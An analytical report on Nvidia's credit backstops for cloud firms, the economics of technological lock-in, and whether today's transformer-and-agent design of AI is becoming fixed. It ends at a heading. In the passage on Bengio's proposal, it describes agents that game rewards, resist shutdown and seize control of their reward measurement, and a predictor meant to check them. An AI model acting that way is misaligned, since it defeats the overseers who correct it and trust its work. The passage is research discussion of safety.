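In late August 2026 Nvidia paused some of its support for cloud companies. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Henriques, 2026) describes a pause in certain credit backstops, which are promises to pay if a borrower can't. *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (The Datatech Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia had halted deals that gave it a share of the cloud companies' revenue, less than two months after introducing them. The Datatech Times is a weak source, and the two accounts may describe the same agreements.

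Nvidia's figures suggest it became more selective but did not withdraw. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October, though the drop could also mean that other customers had started to use the capacity. Its total guarantees, counting the Ohio deal, grew from $108.5 billion to $118 billion. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told analysts in November that Nvidia would continue to support neoclouds but would be "disciplined and selective".

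Henriques also mentions that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $125 billion in a $500 billion financing programme with Wall Street firms. Nvidia's total guarantees had grown by less than $10 billion since August, so most of that $125 billion was presumably not yet in force.

Nvidia could survive a large loss on these deals as long as its main business held up. The $118 billion maximum is less than two quarters of profit at the October rate of $65.3 billion a quarter. A neocloud built around Nvidia's support would have no comparable profits to absorb its losses.

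### Is Nvidia indispensable?

The law professor Nikolas Guggenberger argued in the Los Angeles Times that control of the AI supply chain by a few executives creates single points of failure, so a serious mistake at one company could stall the whole industry. His chief example is Nvidia, because it is the main supplier of chips and is also at the centre of a web of loans and investments.

Share price movements in November 2026 gave this idea some support. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (Addeh, 2026) reports that Nvidia gained $952 billion in market value on the day he returned, a record for any company listed in the United States. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 26.7 per cent in the same rally, according to *Nvidia stock surges 33% as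 Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Gulf News, 2026).

Huang's departure had raised concerns that Nvidia would finance its customers more cautiously, according to Charu Chanana, an investment strategist quoted in ITWeb's *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*. When Kress promised on 17 November that Nvidia's support for its customers would continue, CoreWeave's shares rose 9 per cent in overnight trading, and those of two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, rose more than 10 per cent. But Nvidia announced excellent results at the same time, so her promise may not have been the main cause. Share prices also reflect investors' guesses, and nobody has yet seen what neoclouds would do if Nvidia stopped helping them.

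Henriques argues the opposite, that Nvidia's lead is "narrowing fast" as American competitors grow stronger. The historian Chris Miller says in Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026) that Nvidia's market share had been slipping for about a year and that the leadership shakeup could reduce it further.

Whether rivals are catching up with Nvidia depends on the rival. AMD, the closest competitor among companies that sell similar chips, had data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion in the three months to September, up 97 per cent in a year. Nvidia's was nearly 13 times as large, at $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and had grown 110 per cent. Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, more than tripled its AI chip revenue to $16.7 billion in the three months to August. The serious competition comes from Nvidia's own customers, and Mint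 reports that Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to others.

There is little sign yet that prices are weakening. In August, some of Nvidia's biggest customers were facing price increases of more than 15 per cent on many servers that contain its chips, according to Mint. However, Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter. That could be an early sign of competition, but more expensive memory could also explain it.

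Nvidia has also increased its supply and capacity commitments to its own suppliers, from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October. Multi-year memory purchases account for most of the latest increase, and they leave even less memory for competing chipmakers.

Guggenberger and Henriques could both be right. Google can take sales from Nvidia without taking over its guarantees, so Nvidia's market share could shrink for years while neoclouds still relied on its credit. If that credit became unavailable, the hyperscalers would be much safer than the neoclouds, because they can borrow on their own and several have their own chips. But those chips offer little protection against a failure further up the supply chain, since Nvidia's main rivals also depend on TSMC.

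## What earlier technologies show about lock-in

The ties described so far hold customers who have already chosen a supplier. A popular technology can also win over newcomers who would otherwise have preferred a different one. The economist W. Brian Arthur used a small mathematical model to show how this can happen in a widely cited 1989 article. Economists have argued since then about whether it has happened with any important technology.

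### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption also makes that technology more valuable to the next buyer, perhaps because experience with it leads to better versions or because users need to be compatible with each other. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

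A buyer who prefers A gets a + r·n(A) from technology A and b + r·n(B) from technology B. Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, r is the gain per adoption, and a is larger than b because the buyer prefers A. This buyer chooses B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r. The same condition applies in reverse to buyers who prefer B.

With a preference gap of 2 and a gain of 0.1, the payoffs could look like this:

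| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × adopters of B |

The threshold is 2/0.1 = 20. When A leads by 20 adoptions, a buyer who prefers B finds the two equally good. When A leads by 21, even a buyer who prefers B chooses A, and so does everyone who arrives later.

Until then the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a running score of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later mathematical treatment, describes this as a random walk that stops for good when it hits either of two barriers. If the barriers are at a lead of 21 either way, the walk lasts 21² = 441 adoptions on average, provided that buyers who find the two technologies equally attractive choose the one they originally preferred. Nobody can predict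 the winner at the start, but if A gets 10 adoptions ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 74 per cent.

If lock-in comes after exactly 441 adoptions, the winner has 231 users and the loser has 210. The market still looks almost evenly divided, at 52 per cent to 48, even though the outcome is already settled. Market shares alone are therefore a poor guide to whether lock-in has begun.

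With constant returns, the gain per adoption is zero, so buyers always choose the technology they prefer, however large the other's lead. The lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of the market. After 10,000 adoptions it would typically be around 100, which leaves each technology within about half a percentage point of a 50% share.

Lock-in may also not happen if the gains from adoption run out early. If only the first 15 adoptions added value, neither technology could gain more than 1.5, too little to overcome a preference gap of 2. Arthur accepts that two technologies can share a market in such cases. He also thinks most ways of generating electricity eventually have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites are used up.

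Small subsidies do nothing after lock-in. If A led by 121 adoptions, a buyer who preferred B would still get 10.1 more from A, so a subsidy of 1 for B would not change anyone's choice. A subsidy above 14.1 would send every buyer to B and, if it lasted long enough, could drive out A instead of B. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error.

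### When a firm owns the technology

Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies or set their prices. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro dropped that assumption in their 1986 article *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*. An owner can sell below cost to early buyers and charge more once those buyers have made the technology valuable to others.

In the example above, an owner of A could win over the first buyer who prefers B with a discount just above 2. The necessary discount then falls by 0.1 with each additional user. Even if the owner gave these discounts to every buyer, A would lock in the market after 21 sales at a total cost of about 21, roughly what two buyers get from the technology. Without discounts, lock-in would take 441 adoptions on average, and A would lose half the time. Once A led by 121 users, its owner could charge about 10 more than the price of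 B and still keep every buyer.

A technology's owner can offer discounts to attract early buyers. If nobody owns a competing technology, nobody has a reason to match those discounts. Katz and Shapiro found that the technology with an owner can then win even if it is worse. When both technologies have owners, the advantage goes to the one that will be better later, because its owner has more future profit to spend on early discounts.

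In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that ownership can help the better technology win. They compare competing technologies to two towns where firms benefit from being near each other. A landowner in the better town can charge the first firms little and recover the money from later arrivals. Because the better town will eventually create more wealth, its landowner can afford to bid more for those first firms.

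That argument requires the owner of the better technology to have the money, or find investors who believe in it, and to capture a good part of the benefits. An inventor who publishes a superior method for anyone to use has no future rents to borrow against.

### The QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, kept rearranging the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production and soon settled on a layout very close to the modern one. The typewriter sold slowly at first, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

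Other inventors soon built typewriters without the jamming problem. The ten letters in the main row of one of their layouts, the Ideal, could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. By the mid-1890s the industry was nevertheless moving to QWERTY.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people learned on Remington's keyboard from the beginning. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine, so each additional QWERTY machine gave people more reason to learn QWERTY, and each additional QWERTY typist made the machines more useful to employers. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

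All of this can be true even if QWERTY is no worse than the alternatives. To argue that it is worse, David pointed to a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retrained typists' extra speed covered the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. He also mentioned an Apple advertisement that promised 20 to 40 per cent faster typing.

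Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, attacked this evidence. They pointed out that August Dvorak had been the Navy's expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. They preferred a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, in which typists retraining on the Dvorak layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. Three ergonomic studies they cited put the layout's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent.

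A typist who types for five hours a day and becomes 5 per cent faster saves about 14 minutes a day. Recovering 100 hours of retraining time would then take about 420 working days, or nearly 900 if the gain were 2.3 per cent. Both are far longer than the ten days in David's account. A typist with ten years of typing ahead could still benefit, but an employer whose typists often left would have been sensible to refuse to retrain them.

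Computers have since removed much of the hardware problem. The Apple IIc, on sale when David wrote, had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Few people now need a new machine to change layouts, yet hardly anyone switches. The most likely reason is that the gain is small compared with the nuisance of relearning to type and still having to use QWERTY on other people's computers.

*Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) nevertheless supports part of David's case. Using probability theory and simple electronic searches, Kay found strong evidence that the layout's development depended on particular historical circumstances. That makes QWERTY path dependent whether or not Dvorak's keyboard was better.

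### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think that much of the argument about lock-in runs together three separate claims:

| Claim | Meaning | What it would mean for home video |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | VHS and Beta were equally good, and VHS happened to win |
| Second degree | The choice proves worse later, but nobody could have known | Beta turned out to have more potential than anyone realised |
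| Third degree | People knew of a better choice, or could have known, and had a feasible way to make it | Most buyers preferred Beta but did not know that others did too |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common. They argue that only the third degree would show a market failure that somebody could have fixed, and they knew of no convincing example. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they describe the "juicy version" of the theory as the claim that people are stuck with choices that no longer make sense.

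The history in Liebowitz and Margolis suggests that home video was not a case of the worse product winning, although some people still cite it as one, as does *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. Sony introduced its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours, while Beta had only recently reached two. VHS was outselling Beta in the United States within months, and by 1983 Beta's world share was down to 12 per cent. Consumer Reports judged VHS's picture better in two reviews and Beta's better in one, and found no difference in a fourth.

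Arthur's model leaves out several factors that mattered in the contest between Betamax and VHS. Sony's early lead with Betamax did not protect it because customers wanted longer recordings and most households had yet to buy a recorder. Sony and JVC, which owned the two formats, also matched each other's price cuts and recruited other manufacturers.

A 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also failed to produce lock-in. They tested whether people would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which it lasted, according to the blog post *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021). This is useful evidence about coordination, but a laboratory game cannot reproduce years of training or a factory full of machines.

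The definition of third-degree path dependence also makes an example very hard to find. Liebowitz and Margolis count the trouble of organising a switch as a real cost. If millions of people would gain from changing together but the change would cost too much to organise, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that the market had not failed. They can answer a critic who points to almost any persistent technology by saying that the cost of coordination must have been too high.

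### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (2009, first printed in 1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that they dominate largely because they had a head start. The US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and paid for much of the early development. By the time other reactor types were ready for the civilian market, light water was well established.

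The manufacturers then used their prices to win customers. According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), General Electric and Westinghouse began offering complete plants at a fixed price in 1963, which won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. A fixed price moved the risk of cost overruns from the electricity company to the manufacturer. If no company had owned the technology, there would have been no one to make that offer. The study also credits a government demonstration programme and fast-growing demand for electricity.

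Cowan's evidence that light water reactors were worse was the judgement of people who thought other designs were better. Gas-cooled reactors, for example, can run hotter and turn more of their heat into electricity. But no alternative had been developed for a comparable time, so nobody could compare mature versions of the designs. Liebowitz and Margolis raise the same difficulty about electric cars. Batteries might be much better today if carmakers had worked on them since 1900, but nobody can prove or disprove this.

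Britain built advanced gas-cooled reactors instead of the American pressurised-water design, a type of light-water reactor. The economist David Henderson judged this one of the British government's biggest policy errors, according to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*. His judgement counts against the idea that light water won only through luck.

However, Cowan's theory also predicts that a country building a few reactors of an unusual type would do badly, because it learns less from each one and cannot draw on other countries' experience. Britain's disappointment is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. At most, light water seems to be a case of second-degree path dependence, in which a different early choice might have worked out better but nobody had the information to be sure.

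### Whether leading firms stay in front

A technology can outlast the firm that made it popular. In a 2007 article, *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, the economist John Sutton contrasted two views of how long firms keep their lead. The business historian Alfred Chandler emphasised firms that led their industries for decades, while Joseph Schumpeter emphasised new products that overthrow established firms. Choosing between these views requires knowing how long a leader would stay ahead without any special advantage.

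A lead can last longer than one might expect without lock-in. If a firm starts 20 percentage points ahead of its rival, and a coin toss decides each year whether that lead grows or shrinks by 4 points, the firm has about a 74 per cent chance of going 20 years without being caught. Twenty years in first place would look like lock-in, but the firm's past success does nothing to protect it in this example.

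Sutton's earlier book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), helps explain why a market can stay concentrated even if its leader changes. In some industries, firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising. When such a market grows, the leading firms spend more, and the higher cost of competing leaves room for only a few firms. The theory does not require the same firm to stay on top, so it is consistent with the record of AI models since 2024, in which three developers have taken turns in first place.

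The personal computer shows how a standard can become separated from the company that sponsored it. IBM dominated large computers when it entered the PC market in 1981, and it bought its operating system, DOS, from Microsoft. As more people bought IBM machines with DOS, software companies such as Lotus wrote programs for them, which attracted more buyers. Computer professionals derided DOS, but switching was not worthwhile for users. Arthur recounts this history in Harvard Business Review (1996).

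IBM could not keep the benefit because Microsoft was free to sell DOS to other manufacturers, which built machines that ran the same programs. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. Microsoft kept control of the software standard and could spread its development costs over a huge number of users.

Microsoft's dominance in PCs did not carry over to smartphones. The large stock of PC software was worth much less there because phone buyers had little use for desktop programs. Apple and Google attracted app developers first. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it the following year.

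But Microsoft still had its PC business and the money to try again in other markets. It is now a hyperscaler and a major shareholder in OpenAI. A firm can miss one generation of technology and still be powerful in the next, particularly if its older business remains profitable.

### Three tests for a claim of lock-in

Anyone who claims that an industry is stuck with the wrong technology first has to show that a better alternative exists. The alternative should do better at the tasks people actually have, as VHS did by recording for longer. Experts' dislike of the winner is not enough. Superiority is much harder to show for an undeveloped technology, because its supporters are comparing a working product with a forecast.

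Switching must also be worth its cost, which includes retraining, replacing equipment and lost work during the change. If 1,000 firms each paid 10 to switch and then gained 3 a year for five years, each would gain 5 overall. If the gain were only 1.5 a year, each would lose 2.5, and they should keep the old technology even though the new one is better.

Finally, something must prevent a worthwhile switch. In the profitable version of this example, a firm might get the yearly gain only if most of the others switched too. A firm that switched alone would lose 10, so they might all wait forever. Sometimes a government can coordinate the switch. Arthur uses the side of the road people drive on as an example of lock-in, but Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967.

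None of the best-known cases clearly passes all three tests:

| Technology | Is there a better alternative? | Would switching be worth it? | What prevents it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Possibly, by a few per cent | Doubtful for trained typists | Mostly the effort of relearning |
| VHS (against Beta) | No good evidence | No | The question does not arise |
| Light-water reactors | Unknown, since no rival had equal development | Unknown | Decades of experience with one design |
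| DOS | Probably, in the view of professionals | Not for individual users, according to Arthur | Programs written for DOS |

For Nvidia's CUDA software, the last test is the easiest to pass, at least among small customers who cannot afford to rewrite their code.

The tests are better suited to deciding whether to abandon an established technology than to choosing before one design has become established. In 1955 nobody could have proved whether gas-cooled or light-water reactors would be better after 30 years of work. A government could still have paid to develop both until it knew more, which would have cost much less than replacing hundreds of power stations later.

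The people who choose a technology may also bear only part of the consequences. An electricity company compares reactors by what they cost to build and run, while people living nearby care more about accidents. A safer design could benefit society by more than it costs and still find no buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition counts benefits to everyone, but the owner of the safer design can fund early discounts only from what its customers will eventually pay.

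## Whether the current design of AI is becoming fixed

The leading developers all build AI in much the same way. They train a large transformer on an enormous collection of data to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as a user's approval or a passed test. They run the trained model in data centres full of AI chips. Increasingly, they sell it as an agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision.

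Each of these choices could become fixed without the others. For example, a developer could replace the transformer without giving up selling agents, or the reverse. Evidence that chips hold back new kinds of network therefore does little to explain why companies sell agents.

### A proposal to stop building agents

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants developers to take another path. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces those risks to the way developers train agents. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards results, but no reward captures everything its designers want. An agent rewarded for each customer complaint it closes, for example, may learn to close complaints without resolving them. A very capable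 agent might take control of the system that measures its reward and resist attempts to switch it off.

One proposed alternative, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without trying to change them. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check what an agent is about to do or to help them build more capable AI safely.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers first rewrite the predictor's training data to separate claims from facts. "The bridge is safe" might become "the builder said in May that the bridge is safe", so the predictor would have to estimate whether the builder was right. Training would reward the predictor for explaining the data and never for what happens after people act on its answers.

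Separate code would handle any actions and would withhold any answer that raised the odds of harm too much. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 10,000 if the system doesn't answer and 1 to 100 if it does. Answering raises the odds 100-fold, so code with a tenfold limit would withhold the answer.

The paper also offers a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to understate the danger in many answers at once. If a harmful plan needed 20 particular errors, and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of arising by accident, all 20 would occur once in 10²⁰ cases. But a single flaw in the network might cause all 20, and the proof relies on assumptions about training that make such a flaw unlikely. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and people could still build an agent around the predictor. The paper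 lists requirements for the program that would rewrite the data, but does not supply the program.

Scientist AI would still use neural networks, so existing chips should suit it, but money is a bigger obstacle. Bengio says a system that checks agents must be at least as smart as they are, and that donors, governments or AI companies would have to pay for the large-scale training this requires, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he launched to develop the idea, started in June 2025 with $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. That would have paid for about one day of Anthropic's original rental of Colossus 1.

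Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still prefer agents because they are under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). If he is right about the reason, new chips would not change that preference. It is also too early to say that agents are an inferior technology that the industry is locked into, because nobody has built Scientist AI at full scale.

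### The hardware lottery

Chips may matter more for the choice of network. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

The main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were badly suited to running them. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics processors (GPUs), designed for games and films, did the arithmetic much faster. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

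This arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers. Suppose a text has 1,000 words and a transformer represents each word by 1,000 numbers. A typical training step multiplies this table by a second table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. That takes a billion multiplications and produces a million results. No result depends on any other, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once.

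The LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, needs its result for one word before it can start on the next. If a transformer and a simplified LSTM each needed a billion multiplications to train on a 1,000-word text, the LSTM would have to do them in 1,000 steps of a million each. On a hypothetical chip that does 10 million multiplications at a time, the transformer would finish in 100 rounds, while the LSTM would take 1,000 and leave nine-tenths of the chip idle. A developer could use the idle part by training on ten texts at once, but each text would still take 1,000 rounds. The transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because it also has to finish one word before it starts the next.

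Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. This shows that an unusual idea can be slow to test on the hardware used for AI, but nobody knows whether capsule networks would have turned out better than competing designs.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could favour transformers over text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly. The example is doubtful because most text diffusion models use transformers, and refining many words at once suits a GPU well.

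Hooker put the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and two to three years of work, and noted that a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design chips for models that already have customers. The most advanced chips cost more now, but even $800 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that companies were expected to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. The largest companies could therefore afford to develop chips for other kinds of model if they saw a reason to.

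The way AI is developed and used also influences which chips are made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can write software for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which helps to create a market for them. Chip makers already seem to be following the demand for agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If this continues, the next generation of chips will suit agents even better, and developers of other kinds of AI will find it harder to compete on cost.

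### How much of the hardware is new

The industry buys chips so quickly that old purchases soon make up a small part of its installed compute. If installed compute triples in a year and nobody retires any chips, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If it grows by a factor of g instead, that share is 1 − 1/g.

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Under one year old | Under two years old |
|---|---|---|
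| 3-fold, as in 2025 | 67% | 89% |
| 2.6-fold, as in the latest estimate | 62% | 85% |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% |
| 1.1-fold | 9% | 17% |

The last column assumes the same growth in both years. Retiring old chips would make the stock even younger. If the stock tripled in a year while owners scrapped a quarter of their old chips, 75 per cent of it would be under a year old.

A new design that needs different chips can therefore take over work from installed chips only if it costs less than their electricity and upkeep, because their owners have already paid for them. To win orders for new capacity, it only has to beat the full price of another chip of the current kind. When the stock of chips triples in a year, the new capacity is twice what was installed at the start of the year.

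Older chips make up a slightly larger share of spending than of computing power. If the new chips did 1.5 times as much work per dollar as the old ones, they would account for 67 per cent of the compute but only 57 per cent of the money spent.

New chips often keep an old design. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and at that rate a generation of chips falls below half of the total around four years after its introduction. Blackwell chips have largely replaced the H100 in Nvidia's sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, but customers program both with CUDA and mostly use both for transformers. Software and engineers' habits probably do more to preserve the current design of AI than the chips companies have already bought.

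Contracts for future chips can also make the current design of AI harder to change. Nvidia has already reserved much of what its suppliers will make. OpenAI rents computing power mostly on long contracts, which keep the same chips in its data centres for several years.

Frequent renewal of the chips in use also depends on fast growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If growth in the installed stock fell to 10 per cent a year and no chips were retired, more than 90 per cent of the chips in use would be over a year old, and a new design would have far fewer chances to be adopted.

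### Has research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) looked for signs of lock-in among 1.84 million scientific papers posted online by August 2020. They identified the AI papers by their subject categories and vocabulary. They then used software to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics and dropped 193 that were too general or hard to interpret.

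They measured diversity in three ways: how evenly the papers were spread across topics, how different the topics were from one another, and both together. The first and third measures rose strongly after 2012, then stopped rising from 2017. The second levelled off earlier. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency towards narrowing, but for the most part diversity had stopped growing rather than fallen.

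In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from companies and 1,000 from everyone else, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies published more on advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers).

The evidence was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published. The companies' lower diversity was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only five of the 18 versions of this analysis. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies was also falling by 2020, because other researchers were publishing much more. These findings make it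 hard to attribute the whole trend to a few companies.

A 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared the resources and research output of industry and universities, and found that AI research was shifting towards industry. In North America, the share of new computer science PhDs specialising in AI who went to industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of the work was pricing academics out.

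Computing power is a large part of that cost. Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that the largest recent model from a university used 1 per cent as much compute as the largest one from industry. Papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), so the companies' choices probably influence what other researchers work on.

The shift to industry has continued since then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected data on more than 500 large AI systems. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the systems' combined computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, according to an Epoch AI summary that HumanProgress reprinted. These figures measure who owns the machines, not how varied the designs run on them are. A company could use its machines to test many designs, and a university could use its small share to work on the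 same transformers as everyone else.

Some recent evidence also points to variety in how scientists use AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17 per cent of new biology papers acknowledged help from language models, slightly fewer than acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose models have not yet replaced specialised ones in biology, though they have nearly caught up.

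### What has changed since 2024

The spread of reasoning models shows that the industry can change direction quickly. Until September 2024, developers improved their models mainly with more pre-training. OpenAI then released its first reasoning models, and within about a year every leading developer had its own. Existing stocks of chips did not prevent this change. But reasoning models are still transformers, and developers train them with even more reinforcement learning, so the change took the industry further from what Bengio wants.

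Some developers have also changed the network itself. In a transformer, an operation called attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation when an agent keeps a long record of its work. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with layers that carry forward a short summary of the earlier words, much as an LSTM does. Three-quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, are of this kind. The main models in IBM's Granite 4.0 series, released a month later, have about nine such layers for every attention layer.

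The summary layers work well on GPUs because their designers found ways to train them with matrix multiplication. Hooker's theory would predict this, since an old idea became competitive after researchers adapted it to the chips. This also means existing chips hold back some alternatives less than the comparison with the LSTM suggests.

Hybrids have not clearly won. The Chinese developer MiniMax used one in early 2025, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said forms of attention that need less computation had done worse on complicated reasoning and had less mature software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their best models are built, so outsiders can't tell how much those models differ from the original transformer.

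New chips have so far changed the speed of AI more than its design. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, put a lot of memory on the chip, which speeds up generating text one word at a time. Both mainly sell their chips as a better way to run existing transformers. Etched, a start-up, went further in 2024 and announced a chip that runs only transformers. Hooker mentioned more radical possibilities, such as computing with light or imitating the brain's circuits, but warned that hardware made from new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop.

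### Is a dominant firm the cause?

Vipra and Myers West argue that cloud companies have a strong incentive to keep AI models large because they have already paid for the data centres. This may explain a lack of interest in small models, but it does not explain why the transformer remains the standard design. A cloud company could earn just as much from any other design that used as many chips, and Scientist AI, for example, would use many chips.

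If a dominant firm had imposed the current design, we would expect developers outside its control to build something else. Google has its own chips, cloud business and research laboratories, but it builds the same kind of AI as OpenAI. Chinese developers do too, although Huawei now supplies more of China's AI compute than Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also built for matrix multiplication, which weakens this evidence. Still, a shortage of advanced chips gave DeepSeek a good reason to look for a different design, and it chose to make the transformer more efficient instead, by using only part of the network for each word and compressing what the model keeps in memory.

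Competition can lead firms to choose the same design. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which researchers neglect alternatives because others would get most of the benefit. Suppose a project costs $5 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a design worth $100 billion to the industry, so its expected benefit is $10 billion. A firm that could capture a fifth of the benefit would expect $2 billion and turn the project down, while a dominant firm that could capture four-fifths would expect $8 billion and fund it.

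By that reasoning, breaking up a dominant firm could reduce the variety of research. But the dominant firm already profits from the old design. If half of its $8 billion only replaced those profits, the project would be worth $4 billion to it, and it would turn the project down too.

Several explanations are left, and more than one could be true:

| Why developers build similar AI | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
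|---|---|---|
| A dominant firm imposes the design | Developers outside its control choose differently | Mostly against: Google and Chinese developers chose similar designs |
| It suits existing chips | Some alternatives need no more calculations but cost more to run | Capsule networks run slowly, but their value is unknown |
| Developers imitate each other | They switch soon after a competitor succeeds | Reasoning models spread within about a year |
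| They have the same incentives | Groups with nothing to sell choose differently | LawZero does, but it is one small nonprofit |
| The design is better | Alternatives lose even with equal money and effort | The LSTM fell further behind as models grew |

Imitation and merit are the hardest to tell apart, because developers copy what works. A firm provides better evidence of the current design's merit if it tries an alternative and drops it after its own tests, as MiniMax did, than if it never tries one. Even then, the alternative may have lost partly because fewer people had worked on its software.

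A fair experiment would give several teams the same budget to develop different designs, then compare the calculations and money each design needs to reach the same quality. If a new design needed half as many calculations as a transformer, but existing chips ran them at a fifth of the speed, it would cost 2.5 times as much because of the chips. A design that cost more and also needed more calculations would probably just be worse. If a design were cheaper on existing chips and still nobody adopted it, imitation or shared incentives would be a likelier explanation than the chips.

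The teams would also have to build models of very different sizes, because most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would not have shown up in tests on small models.

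## Whether automated AI research would make a lead permanent

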